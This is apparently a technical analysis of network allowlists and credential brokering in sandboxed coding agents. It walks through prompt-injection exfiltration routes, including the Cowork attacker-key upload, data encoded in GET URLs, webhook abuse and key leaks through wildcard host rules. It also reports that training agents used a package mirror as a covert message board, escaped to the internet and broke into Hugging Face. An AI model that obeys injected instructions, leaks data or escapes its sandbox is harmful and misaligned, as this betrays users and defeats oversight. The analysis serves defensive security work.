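|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud sessions | GitHub operations | A separate GitHub proxy and the repository's own rules |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | MCP connectors | The customer's choice of connectors |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Requests to hosts with a stored key | The list of hosts saved with the key |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Claude Code's connection to Anthropic | Anthropic's controls on its own servers |
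| Codex cloud | Setup scripts | OpenAI's general security proxy and the customer's review of the script |
| Copilot cloud agent | MCP servers | The customer's choice of servers and of the credentials they hold |
| Copilot cloud agent | Setup steps | The customer's review of the setup file |

Anthropic's GitHub proxy works at every network access level, including "None". It accepts API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It also rejects attempts to delete a branch or to push anything other than a branch.

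The proxy no longer appears to check which branch a push updates. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described such a limit in July 2026, but the current documentation says the proxy doesn't restrict branches. If the bug report tells the agent to overwrite the main code, the company now has to rely on branch protection rules it sets on GitHub. Those rules are also outside the sandbox, but Anthropic warns that they don't stop a session if the user's connected GitHub access can bypass them.

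MCP connectors don't need their hosts on the allowlist because Anthropic's servers contact the outside tools. If the company has connected its chat service, for example, a deceived agent might post the company's code there even though the sandbox can't reach the service directly. Anthropic advises customers to turn off connectors they don't need.

Connectors depend on Claude Code's own link to the model, which Anthropic keeps open at every access level. The customer can't filter this link with the allowlist and has to rely on how Anthropic's servers handle what arrives. If the allowlist leaves out the host for artifacts (pages and small apps made with Claude), Claude Code can still read the organisation's artifacts through Anthropic over the same link.

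Saving a key usually also gives sessions access to the host it is for. If the company saves its payment key as what Anthropic calls a network secret, sessions can reach `api.payments.example` even when the access level would otherwise block it. A few hosts are exceptions, including GitHub and the main public package registries. Someone who reviews only the list of allowed domains will miss the hosts approved this way.

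Codex's setup scripts send their traffic through a proxy that OpenAI runs for security and to prevent abuse, but the agent's allowlist doesn't apply to that traffic. The main safeguard is the customer's control over what the script does, but an install hook in the repository could get around it. Claude Code's setup scripts are more restricted because they follow the environment's network access level, so package installations fail when the level is "None".

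Copilot's firewall has the largest gap. It covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the customer's setup steps, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. Claude Code's local sandbox also restricts only Bash commands. The file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic notes that other isolation methods enclose the whole Claude Code process and restrict these parts too.

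GitHub doesn't describe another network filter for Copilot's MCP servers, so the customer has to choose them carefully. Suppose the company has given Copilot an MCP server that can fetch web pages. The bug report could tell the agent to put some of the shop's code in a web address and ask that server to open it. The firewall wouldn't block the request, because the agent wouldn't need to run a Bash command to make it.

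## What permission to reach a domain allows

Routing all traffic through one proxy lets the operator choose which hosts the sandbox can contact. Premise 3 is that these hosts cannot pass the data they receive to a hostile party.

An allowlist entry can be read as a *destination filter* or a *capability grant*. As a destination filter, the entry `api.payments.example` specifies where traffic may go, so the shop only has to decide whether it trusts the payment company. As a capability grant, the same entry lets code in the sandbox use every function the payment company offers at that address, with any account whose key the code can present. Even an honest payment company will store data sent to it through a stranger's account. Anthropic thought of its allowlists as destination filters until a flaw in its desktop agent Cowork led its engineers to prefer the capability-grant reading.

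### The Cowork disclosure

Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and the virtual machine can reach only a fixed list of domains. The list includes Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) noted on 14 January 2026 that the list was meant to stop injected instructions from sending files to strangers. A security firm published a way around it the same day.

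PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. In the firm's demonstration, a user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a guide like those people find online. The guide contains a key to the attacker's Anthropic account and instructions in text too small and pale to see. Without needing anyone's approval at any step, Claude follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate to that account. The attacker can then open the file and ask Claude questions about it.

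The other premises did not prevent the theft. The request left through a channel Anthropic had provided, and the proxy allowed it because the destination was on the list. Premise 4 keeps the user's credentials from getting out, and they stayed in the laptop's keychain, outside the virtual machine. But it doesn't stop a hostile credential from coming in, and the theft used the attacker's key, which had arrived inside the document.

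A stronger model didn't prevent the theft either. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but PromptArmor also used a different document to get Opus 4.5 to upload customer records. These were single demonstrations, so they show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but didn't fix the problem. On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine.

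### Checking the account as well as the address

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. Each virtual machine receives a *session token*, a limited credential that is valid for one run and identifies that run to Anthropic's services. The proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects a request with the attacker's key even though it is addressed to Anthropic's API.

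The theft reached Anthropic's servers as an ordinary upload, in which a customer with a valid key stored a file in their own account. Anthropic says that its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one by any other API client, so they can't make this check. The network address wouldn't identify a Cowork request either, because the user's laptop may also run other programs that legitimately use other Anthropic accounts. The check therefore has to run inside the virtual machine, where the origin of the request is known. A provider that hosts the sandbox could make the same check from outside the machine, because it controls the surrounding network.

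The proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so code that gained administrator rights there might be able to alter or bypass it. Premise 3 therefore now depends on premise 2 for Cowork. The repair covers only one destination. Anthropic's API is on the default allowlist for Claude Code's cloud sessions too, but Anthropic describes the token check only for Cowork.

### Three default lists

The main coding agents come with ready-made allowlists of software sources, which differ in length and in other ways. GitHub lists all of Copilot's sources in *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its allowlist reference.

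| | Claude Code cloud sessions | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for the agent | List on | No internet access; the customer can turn on the "Common dependencies" list | List on |
| Entries | Well over 100 | 71 | About 216 |
| Wildcards | At least 12 | None, though entries seem to cover subdomains | 6 |
| Shared cloud hosting | All addresses under `amazonaws.com`, `googleapis.com` and Cloudflare's R2 storage domain | `azure.com` and `google.com` | Mostly single storage accounts or folders |

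The number of entries is a poor guide to how much a list allows. A *wildcard* such as `*.amazonaws.com` covers every name with that ending, including storage that any Amazon customer can rent. OpenAI's list has no wildcards, but its entries seem to cover subdomains too. The list includes `npmjs.org` but not `registry.npmjs.org`, where JavaScript's package manager, npm, normally gets its packages, so the entry would be of little use if it didn't cover subdomains. Seventy-one domains with all their subdomains can include far more servers than 216 mostly specific names.

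Suppose the hostile bug report gets the agent to send the shop's latest commit to storage that the attacker rents from Amazon. Claude Code's default list would allow the request because it includes every Amazon subdomain. Copilot's firewall would block it because the Amazon storage on its list is GitHub's own. For Google's storage service, GitHub lists particular folders, such as the one for Dart programming language packages. Codex would block the request under its default setting and under "Common dependencies", which doesn't include Amazon's domain.

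The attacker could switch to a server under `azure.com`, where Microsoft's cloud customers can get addresses for their own machines. Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Codex through that allowlist entry, and PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) reported in May that the attack still worked. The firm rates "Common dependencies" as high risk, partly because attackers can read the published list and plan for it. It rates a custom list as medium risk because many ordinary services let anyone open an account and could be misused as Anthropic's API was. PromptArmor sells monitoring for AI products and the ratings are its own judgement, but the Cowork case supports its reasoning about custom lists.

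Besides storage services, Claude Code's list includes Datadog and Honeycomb, which collect logs and measurements from their customers' programs. Many developers have good reason to use these services, but an attacker with an account at either company could give the agent a key and receive the shop's code as log entries.

### Why package registries stay on the list

A customer could remove the log collectors and the shared storage, but the package registries are harder to give up. The checkout code depends on packages by outside developers, and the agent can't run the shop's tests without them.

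By default, Codex installs packages only during the setup phase, so that the agent can work offline. That works if setup installed the right packages. But if the checkout bug comes from an outdated payment library, the agent needs access to the package registry to install a newer version and try the fix.

Almost anyone can publish on public registries, which makes them useful but also lets data out. An agent that followed the bug report could put the shop's code in a new package and publish it for the attacker to download. Anthropic never adds a customer's stored keys to requests for the main public registries, so the agent couldn't use one to publish under the company's name. But the bug report could contain the attacker's own registry key, just as the document in the Cowork case contained the attacker's key.

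### Read-only requests

An operator can let the agent download packages from the registry but not publish to it by allowing only HTTP methods that normally read data. Codex has a setting for this. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, can apply a similar rule to each host separately. The example policy in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* gives the agent read-only access to the npm registry.

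On a promotional page for OpenShell, NVIDIA recommends permitting GET requests while blocking the POST or PUT requests that an agent could use to exfiltrate data. This rule would stop the script in the original bug report even if its destination were on the allowlist, because the script sends the commit in a POST request. But a GET request also carries data in its URL. The bug report could instead tell the agent to open a page whose URL contains an encoded piece of the commit. Once the request reaches the server, the data has left the sandbox, even if the server replies that the page does not exist.

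Agents have found this method without an attacker's help. While investigating a security incident in 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents in training had passed messages to one another by writing them into web addresses, which a shared index page stored.

How well a read-only rule protects against an attacker depends on whether they can see the addresses the agent requests. The operators of a public registry can see them in their logs, but someone with an ordinary account there can't. Public download counts might reveal a little, but far too slowly to carry much code. If the attacker runs the server, as is possible under `azure.com`, they can read every address the agent requests. A read-only rule is therefore strong protection at a registry but very weak protection at shared hosting.

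The HTTP method is also only a rough guide to whether a request changes anything. Git uses POST both to download code from GitHub over HTTPS and to upload it, so a rule that blocks all POST requests also blocks these downloads.

### Paths and programs

A path rule, which GitHub offers for Copilot, allows access to only part of a host. It works well where the path identifies the owner, as with Google's storage folders.

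NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* applies the idea to a job much like the checkout repair. Claude Code writes a small program and tries to upload it to GitHub. OpenShell's default policy allows only reading from GitHub, so the proxy blocks the request before it gets there and logs the method, the path and the reason. The user then loads a new policy that lets git upload to one repository. If a bug report told the agent to use git to push the shop's code to the attacker's repository, the proxy would refuse because the path would be different. But the path doesn't name the branch, so this rule can't stop the agent from overwriting the main code.

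A path rule couldn't have stopped the Cowork theft either, because uploads to the user's account and the attacker's account use the same path at Anthropic's API and differ only in the key.

OpenShell can also limit which programs may contact a host. It identifies each program from the kernel's record of the running file, so a program can't get past the rule by giving itself a false name. A rule that lets only the package manager contact the registry would block the download tool in the bug report's script. But package managers often run on general-purpose interpreters. NVIDIA's npm rule also admits Node.js, which can run any JavaScript file, so an attacker can get around the rule by writing the script in JavaScript.

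The policy in NVIDIA's tutorial shows how a rule for one program can undo a rule for another. It restricts git to a single repository, but a separate block for installing Python packages lets Python reach `github.com` and `api.github.com` with no limits on method or path. If OpenShell applies the two blocks independently, as their layout suggests, a Python script could use the attacker's GitHub key to save the shop's code in the attacker's repository. This is inferred from the sample file, and nobody has published a demonstration.

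### Rules for each operation

Some services accept many kinds of request at a single path. With GitHub's GraphQL API, requests to read an issue and to delete a repository go to the same address, and only the body distinguishes them. OpenShell can inspect the body and allow, for example, all read operations plus the one that creates an issue.

The operator has to turn on this examination, and the sample policy in NVIDIA's tutorial doesn't. The policy allows any POST request to GitHub's GraphQL path, although the tutorial says it denies access to unlisted repositories. It would therefore forward a GraphQL request to change an unlisted repository, and only the limits of the GitHub key could stop the change. Anthropic's GitHub proxy for cloud sessions refuses all GraphQL requests, which closes the gap but breaks the `gh pr` and `gh issue` commands that many developers use for pull requests and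 issues.

OpenShell has similar rules for MCP tools. An operator can let the agent search a company's issue tracker and create issues while denying it a tool that sends email. But OpenShell doesn't yet check the arguments the agent passes to a permitted tool. If the bug report asks the agent to paste the latest commit into a new issue, the proxy allows it because creating issues is permitted. If the tracker is public, the attacker can then read the commit there.

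A rule that inspected arguments would still have to distinguish a helpful extract of code from a stolen one, since a genuine report of the checkout bug might well quote the faulty lines. NVIDIA's security guidance, which is more cautious than its promotional page, describes each allowed endpoint as a potential path for exfiltration and advises operators to add only those the task needs.

### Servers that fetch for the caller

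Some servers contact other servers when a caller asks them to. The outbound proxy controls the sandbox's request to the approved server, but not the request that server makes next.

Payment services commonly offer such a function. A shop can register a web address, and the payment service sends a notice there whenever someone places an order. An agent that followed the bug report could register the attacker's address, place a test order and put part of the shop's code in the order's description. The payment service would then send the code to the attacker. The agent would have used the right host and the company's own test account, so checking the host and the account wouldn't prevent this. The operator would have to block the function that registers addresses.

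Anthropic's fix for Cowork addressed the same weakness. Besides checking the session token, the new proxy blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sandbox.

Package mirrors are designed to fetch packages for the caller. A *mirror* is a server inside a company's network that supplies copies of public packages, so sandboxes don't need to contact the public registries. OpenAI gave its research sandboxes access to a mirror product called Artifactory so that agents could install packages with little direct contact with the internet.

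In May 2026, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own until the mirror became a message board. They did this with the shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without exploiting any flaw. Later that month, agents exploited a flaw that let them reach the internet through the mirror. In this kind of attack, called *server-side request forgery*, the caller tricks a server into making a request that the caller couldn't make directly.

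In early July, after agents had taken over the mirror and caused an outage, OpenAI withdrew the shared credentials from new jobs and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. Within days, agents were leaving messages in folder names instead. They also reached the internet through a different flaw in the mirror, and some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

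These agents were more likely to attack a mirror than an agent repairing a shop would be, because OpenAI was testing many of them on hacking tasks without the safeguards it uses in its products. But the message board required only a server that many agents could write to, not hacking skill. OpenAI now prohibits high-risk research jobs from reaching the internet indirectly as well as directly, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they can still use.

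### The form of premise 3 that survives

If Premise 3 means that no approved host can pass data to a hostile party, it is false for all three default lists. The narrower claim that no request the controls allow delivers data to an account, a log or another server that a hostile party can read can be true, but the operator has to establish it separately for each destination.

For the checkout job, the registry qualifies if the agent can only read from it. GitHub qualifies if every program in the sandbox is limited to the shop's repository and outsiders can't read that repository. The payment service qualifies if the proxy rejects any key except the shop's test key and blocks the function that registers addresses for notices.

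For Amazon's services, OpenShell can enforce the condition on keys. It removes whatever authorisation the sandbox supplied and signs the request with the operator's credentials, so an attacker's key never reaches Amazon. But an attacker can still set up a storage area that accepts files from other customers. Unless the operator's key is limited to the company's storage, the policy also has to name the storage the agent may use, which `*.amazonaws.com` doesn't do.

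An agent that has to browse the open web can't satisfy even the narrower version, because any site it visits might belong to the attacker. PromptArmor advises against giving Codex unrestricted access unless the environment contains no sensitive data, so the shop's private code couldn't be there.

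## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An allowlist rarely blocks every way out of the sandbox, so the hosted design is also meant to leave no keys inside for an attacker to steal. Premise 4 is that credential values never enter the sandbox. The checkout agent still needs the payment service's test key, so something outside the sandbox has to supply it.

The shop could put the key in an environment variable, but in Claude Code's cloud sessions, any command Claude runs can read the variables a customer sets. The script in the bug report could collect all of these variables with one short command. Anthropic also warns that in a shared environment, every member's sessions load them. Pluto Security (2026), a security firm, explored Managed Agents from inside a sandbox and found that the agent could also read mounted files and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), so a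 key is no safer in either place.

A secrets manager stores keys in encrypted form, but OpenAI's *Sandbox security* notes that copying a stored secret into the sandbox still exposes it to the agent's code.

Providers keep credentials from the agent in four ways. They delete the credential before the agent starts, add it to requests at the proxy, replace the agent's limited credential with the real one outside the sandbox, or have an external service make the whole call.

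### Deleting secrets before the agent starts

Codex cloud lets customers store a value as an environment variable, which lasts for the whole task, or as a secret, which only setup scripts can read. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, an OpenAI staff member explained that Codex puts secrets in a temporary file for the setup script and deletes the file right afterwards, before the agent phase. Codex previously kept secrets in environment variables for the whole task.

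Deleting that file doesn't delete copies. The developer who started the thread needed a GitHub token to download private packages, and their setup script configured git to insert `${GITHUB_TOKEN}` into every GitHub address. The shell replaces the variable with the actual token before git runs, and git saves the token in a settings file in the home directory. An agent that later opens the file can read it. The OpenAI employee advised the developer to run these git commands in the setup script but didn't mention that they save a copy of the token.

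OpenAI doesn't describe any step that removes such a copy. Later tasks, including colleagues' tasks on some plans, start from the saved container, so an agent working on any of them could read the token. This follows from the documentation, but nobody has published a test of it. A setup script can avoid the problem by deleting the git setting as its last step. Codex also blocks internet access by default, which helps, but an agent could still write the token into a file that it includes in its fix.

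This method doesn't protect a secret during setup. Setup has internet access, so an install hook in a compromised package could send the secret out before Codex deletes it.

It also can't supply the payment key, because Codex deletes the key before the checkout agent runs the tests that need it. The shop would have to store the key as an ordinary environment variable, which the agent can read.

### Adding the key at the proxy

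Claude Code's cloud sessions can use a key throughout the agent phase without holding it. The customer saves it as a *network secret*, which specifies the hosts that may receive the key, the header that carries it (a header is a labelled line sent with a web request) and the value. For the payment service, the shop would enter:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Host | `api.payments.example` |
| Header | `Authorization`, with the prefix `Bearer` |
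| Value | The test key |

If a request's host matches the saved host, the proxy adds the saved header with its prefix and value. A test order then works like this:

1. Claude runs a command that sends an order to `https://api.payments.example/orders` without a key.
2. The request leaves the virtual machine and reaches Anthropic's proxy, which has to decrypt it to change its headers.
3. The proxy compares the host with the saved entry and finds a match.
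4. The proxy adds the header `Authorization: Bearer`, followed by the test key.
5. The proxy sends the request to the payment service, which replies as if the agent had supplied the key.

According to Anthropic, the key isn't in the session's environment variables or any file. If the script in the bug report sends a request to a different approved host, the proxy doesn't add the key.

Many programs won't start without a key, so other products put a *placeholder*, a string that grants no access, in the environment variable meant for the key. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key if the request is going to a permitted host and the placeholder is in a permitted part of it. Tracekit Box works this way, as do the *vaults* (credential stores outside the sandbox) that Anthropic offers for Managed Agents and OpenAI offers for its hosted sandboxes. Anthropic's vaults served only MCP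 connections when Managed Agents launched in April 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* later announced placeholders for command-line programs.

Docker uses both approaches, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. For well-known services such as GitHub, its proxy overwrites the authorisation header with the user's credential. For custom secrets, it replaces a placeholder. The choice of approach matters if the bug report supplies the attacker's own key, as the hostile document did in the Cowork theft. Overwriting the header discards that key, so the data goes to the company's account, provided the service reads keys only from that header. A proxy that only replaces placeholders would leave the attacker's key in place.

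With OpenAI's vaults, the shop has to list `api.payments.example` twice, once to let the sandbox connect and once to let the proxy supply the key. This takes more work than in Claude Code, where saving the key also allows connections to the host, but it keeps the list of allowed domains complete.

OpenAI's shell tool lets a model run commands in a hosted container. OpenAI's *Shell* refers to the tool's credentials as domain secrets, each with a domain, a name and a value. The agent's commands use the name, such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate component applies the value only for approved destinations.

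The products also handle credentials differently during setup. Docker can supply a credential during installation and stop supplying it before the agent launches, which would let a setup script download private packages without holding the token. Claude Code's network secrets don't work in setup scripts, because Claude Code connects to the proxy only after setup finishes.

Docker can also run a command on the user's computer to fetch a fresh credential when the proxy needs one. It warns users to keep the programs behind that command out of any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could edit one of them, and Docker would run the edited program outside the sandbox.

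### Limiting which requests carry the key

If the host rule is too broad, the proxy can send the key to an attacker. Suppose the payment company lets merchants run their own servers at addresses such as `toys.payments.example`, and the shop saves its key for `*.payments.example`. An attacker could open a merchant account and use the bug report to send the agent to the attacker's server. Because the server's address matches the rule, the proxy would add the real key to the request, and the attacker could read it in the server's logs.

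OpenAI's vaults and Tracekit Box accept only exact host names. Claude Code accepts wildcards from most customers, but team members without an administrator role can enter only a single host. Managed Agents also has an "unrestricted" setting, in which the proxy replaces the placeholder in requests to any host. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* strongly recommends listing specific hosts instead. To steal a credential under the unrestricted setting, an attacker needs only one server that the sandbox can reach.

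Wildcards can also lead the proxy to send the wrong key. Suppose someone at the shop saved a live payment key for `*.payments.example` and later added the test key for `api.payments.example`. Both match the agent's request. Anthropic says the list shows no warning when two secrets overlap and the proxy sends only one of them, but it doesn't say which. The agent might create its test orders with the live key.

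Sometimes the rule has to cover the path as well. A private registry for container images may reply to clients with the address of a different server where they should log in. If Docker's proxy followed any such reply, a hostile registry could redirect the password to an attacker's server. The proxy therefore accepts only the registry's own host, a few built-in pairs of registry and login server, and any login address the user has entered. The entered address has to match exactly, so Docker refuses if the two differ by even a slash at the end.

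*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that limits every secret this way. Its proxy adds a secret only if the host, the HTTP method and the start of the path all match. The shop could then supply the test key for creating orders but not for registering the addresses that receive payment notices. All 80 of Zhao's test attacks failed, including attempts to misuse permitted hosts, but Zhao designed both the system and the attacks.

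Anthropic never sends network secrets to its own API, the main public package registries, or GitHub, which has a separate proxy. It doesn't explain the registry rule, but without it a saved key would be sent with every routine download. The rule also prevents a company from using a network secret to download private packages from npm's public registry. Docker can supply a key for private npm packages on GitHub's registry.

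### When a service returns the key

Even the service a key is meant for can put it into the sandbox by repeating it in a reply, for instance in an error message that quotes the request's headers. OpenAI's example of a domain secret asks the model to send a key to httpbin.org, a public testing site, at an address that returns the headers it receives, and to report what it sees. The site would receive the real value and send it back. OpenAI says that raw values don't appear in the text the model sees, so something presumably removes them from the reply, but OpenAI doesn't describe how.

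An attacker could also get the key through a legitimate service that returns it to the agent. By default, Managed Agents replaces placeholders in both request headers and bodies. In the bug report, the attacker could tell the agent to create a test order with the placeholder in its description. The proxy would replace the placeholder, the payment service would store the real key as the description, and the agent would read it when it looked up the order. This is a deduction from the documentation, not a demonstrated attack. Customers can prevent it by limiting replacement to headers, which Anthropic describes as the narrower configuration.

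Docker's *Credentials*, an older version of its guidance, says the proxy replaces a custom placeholder anywhere in traffic to the right host. Docker seems to have tightened this rule since, and the proxy now replaces the placeholder only in chosen headers. Box goes further and blocks a placeholder that appears anywhere else in traffic it can read. In one of Ghosh's tests, the proxy refused a request that carried the placeholder in the wrong header. Box also records the attempt, so the operator learns that something in the sandbox is misusing the key.

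Docker and Box also search replies for the key. They look for the plain value and several encoded forms, because a service may encode text before returning it. They also refuse partial replies, because otherwise the agent could ask for a reply in two pieces, with half the key in each, and neither piece would match.

This kind of cleaning is hard to get right. Fuzzing found three ways for a key to get through Box's filter:

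- Replies with certain unusual status codes skipped the filter.
- The text that covered a key could combine with neighbouring characters to spell the key again.
- If one key contained another, the filter could leave part of the longer key visible.

Ghosh fixed all three, but no filter can recognise every change a service might make. Docker acknowledges that a service could split a secret across separate fields. Its proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket messages (two-way traffic over a connection that stays open), and its cleaning applies only to custom secrets. Customers are safer if they save keys only for services that have no reason to repeat them.

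| Product | Hosts | Where the key can go | Keys in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code network secrets | Exact names or wildcards | The saved header | No cleaning described |
| Managed Agents vaults | A list, or any host | Headers, body or both | Not cleaned |
| OpenAI vaults | Exact names | Headers | No cleaning described |
| Docker custom secrets | Exact names or wildcards | Chosen headers | Common forms masked |
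| Tracekit Box | Exact names | One header | Common forms masked |

### Swapping a limited credential for the real one

Claude Code's cloud sessions give git a limited credential for Anthropic's GitHub proxy. When the agent pushes its fix, git sends the changes to the proxy with this credential. The proxy verifies the credential, checks that the operation is allowed, swaps in the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request. Unlike a placeholder, which only marks where a key belongs, the limited credential also authenticates the request to the proxy.

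Anthropic's account of Managed Agents seems to contradict itself about git. It says that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, but also that Anthropic uses each repository's access token to clone the code and wires the token into the local git remote. A *remote* is the saved address that git pushes to, so if the token is part of that address, it is in plain text in the repository's `.git/config` file, and `git remote -v` would print it. hi120ki's blog post *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* describes the token as embedded in the remote, yet concludes that code in the sandbox can't access credentials. That conclusion is wrong if the token is in the saved address.

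Anthropic's two statements are consistent if the git remote points to a proxy outside the sandbox and the proxy adds the token, as in Claude Code. Git would push and pull normally, and the agent would never handle the token. This is the most likely explanation, because Anthropic presents the arrangement as one of its two ways of keeping tokens out of reach. But Anthropic doesn't describe the mechanism, and the agent could also avoid "handling" the token if git read it from a file in the sandbox, where the bug report's script could read it too. Customers can check by running `git remote -v` in a test session and looking through git's saved settings.

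### Letting an outside service make the call

With an MCP tool, the agent only asks for an action, and a service outside the sandbox sends the request that carries the credential. Suppose the shop has connected its issue tracker to Managed Agents, and Claude wants to comment on the bug report:

1. Claude names the tool and supplies the text of the comment.
2. The call goes to a dedicated proxy, together with a session token.
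3. The proxy uses the token to find the session's vault and fetches the credential saved for that tool's server.
4. The proxy sends the comment with the credential and returns the result.

Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential. Pluto Security called this the platform's strongest security property after testing it in April 2026. But Pluto worked from inside the sandbox, so its test provides little evidence about how well Anthropic protects the vault itself.

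This method also handles temporary tokens better. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program without giving it a password. The program gets a short-lived access token and a refresh token for getting new ones. If a program in the sandbox used a placeholder to renew its access token, the reply would contain the new token, and Managed Agents wouldn't redact it. For MCP tools, Anthropic and OpenAI can both renew the token outside the sandbox. Anthropic sends every renewal request to an address that the customer can't change after saving the credential.

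A vault hides the credential from the agent but doesn't control which colleagues can use it. As hi120ki points out, anyone with API access to the same Anthropic workspace can attach another person's vault to a session and act on that person's accounts.

Products also differ in how quickly running sessions stop using a replaced or deleted key. Managed Agents checks the vault periodically, so a change reaches running sessions without a restart. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, a running session keeps the old key. Claude Code's network secrets stay attached to running sessions even after the customer archives the environment, so Anthropic advises deleting unwanted secrets before archiving. If someone has stolen the key itself, the shop also has to cancel it with the payment service.

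### Signatures, databases and certificates

Placeholders work only if the program sends the key itself. Amazon's APIs instead ask the program to prove that it has the key by signing each request. In simplified form, the program computes

signature = HMAC(key, request)

where HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. The program sends the signature but not the key. If it has only a placeholder, it sends HMAC(placeholder, request), which doesn't match the signature Amazon expects. The proxy can't fix this by replacing text, because the placeholder isn't anywhere in the request.

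A proxy can discard a request's signature and compute a new one, as NVIDIA's OpenShell does for requests to Amazon. OpenAI recommends that customers keep the key in their own application and give the agent a tool that calls the application to carry out the signed operation.

The shop's own tests could fail for the same reason. Payment services often sign the notices they send, and the shop's code checks those signatures with a shared secret. If the code has only a placeholder for that secret, it would reject a genuine notice. Tests that create their own notices can sign and check them with a made-up secret.

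Git can use SSH keys to connect to a server and to sign commits. Docker connects the sandbox to an SSH agent, a program on the user's computer that holds the private keys. Code in the sandbox can request a signature but can't read or copy a key. The developer in the Codex thread also wanted to sign commits and planned to install the signing key from the setup script, which would have left another readable copy.

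Replacing a placeholder password can fail even over HTTP. In *basic authentication*, the program joins the username and password and encodes the result, so a proxy that searches for the exact placeholder would miss it. A proxy that writes the whole header avoids this problem, and Claude Code's form accepts a username and password.

Most databases don't use HTTP, but OpenAI's and Docker's proxies supply secrets only over HTTPS, and OpenAI's does so on only two ports. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, also require a proof computed from the password instead of the password itself, so the proxy would have nothing to replace. For the checkout job, the simplest solution is a database inside the sandbox with invented data and a throwaway password. If the agent needs the company's real database, a tool outside the sandbox can hold the password and run the queries.

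*Client certificates* prove a program's identity while it sets up an encrypted connection. The program signs part of the exchange with a private key. A proxy that decrypts traffic makes its own connection to the service, so it would need to hold the certificate and private key. Neither Managed Agents' vaults nor OpenAI's vaults have a credential type for client certificates. The customer can instead put the service behind a tool or, if the proxy can pass the connection through without decrypting it, keep the private key in the sandbox, where the agent can read it.

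### Credentials that stay in the sandbox

Some credentials have to be in the sandbox because software there must identify itself to outside services. In Managed Agents, Pluto Security found a token for the outbound proxy in the environment variables, where any program could read it. The token was valid for four hours and listed the hosts the session could reach, so an attacker who read it would learn where they could send stolen data. But the proxy refused the token when Pluto tried it from another container, so an attacker would gain little by copying it elsewhere.

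OpenAI has a similar credential, called an *environment key*, for customers who run sandboxes on their own machines. A program in the sandbox uses the key to connect to OpenAI, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agent's code can read it. The key can only connect environments. The customer's main application key can start agent sessions and may also be able to manage vaults, so OpenAI tells customers to keep it outside the sandbox. An attacker who steals an environment key might still be able to connect their own machine, so the customer should revoke the key if they suspect theft.

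Box seems to need no such credential. Each virtual machine has its own proxy on the host, so the connection itself shows which machine sent a request.

Other keys enter the sandbox by accident. If someone once committed a live payment key to the shop's repository, cloning the repository copies the key in, and none of the four methods removes it. Box leaves out common credential files, such as `.env`, and refuses to start if any workspace file contains the value of a secret it manages. A live key that nobody has registered with Box could still get in through an ordinary settings file.

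### The four methods compared

| | Deletion | Substitution | Exchange | Brokered call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Codex cloud secrets | Claude Code network secrets, OpenAI vaults, Docker, Tracekit Box | Claude Code's GitHub proxy | MCP tools in Managed Agents |
| What the agent's code can read | Nothing, unless setup left a copy | A placeholder or nothing | A limited credential | The tool's result |
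| Can the agent use the credential? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the tool |
| Main way the real value could leak | A copied file or a hostile package during setup | A broad host rule or a reply that repeats the key | A fault in the proxy | A tool that returns the credential |
| Signed requests | During setup only | Only if the proxy signs again | Not designed for this | Yes, if the tool signs |
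| Database logins | During setup only | No | Not designed for this | Yes, if the tool runs the queries |
| Client certificates | During setup only | Only if the proxy holds the certificate | Not designed for this | Yes, if the tool holds the certificate |

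## What an agent can still do with a credential it cannot read

Even if the broker works perfectly and the script in the bug report finds no payment key, the script can still send an order to the payment service, and the proxy will add the key. Keeping the key outside the sandbox prevents code inside from holding it, but not from causing the proxy to use it. Premise 5, that the credentials the broker supplies let the agent do only what the task requires, is meant to limit such use.

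### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about this problem from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, and one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

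Hardy calls the compiler a *confused deputy* because it acted with authority from two sources and couldn't keep them apart. It should have used its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file.

A proxy that adds credentials can make the same mistake. It checks that the host matches, then adds a key that gives the request the company's authority. But whoever is steering the agent chooses what the request does. A request for a test order that the employee wanted can be identical to one prompted by a stranger's text in a bug report, and the proxy adds the key to both.

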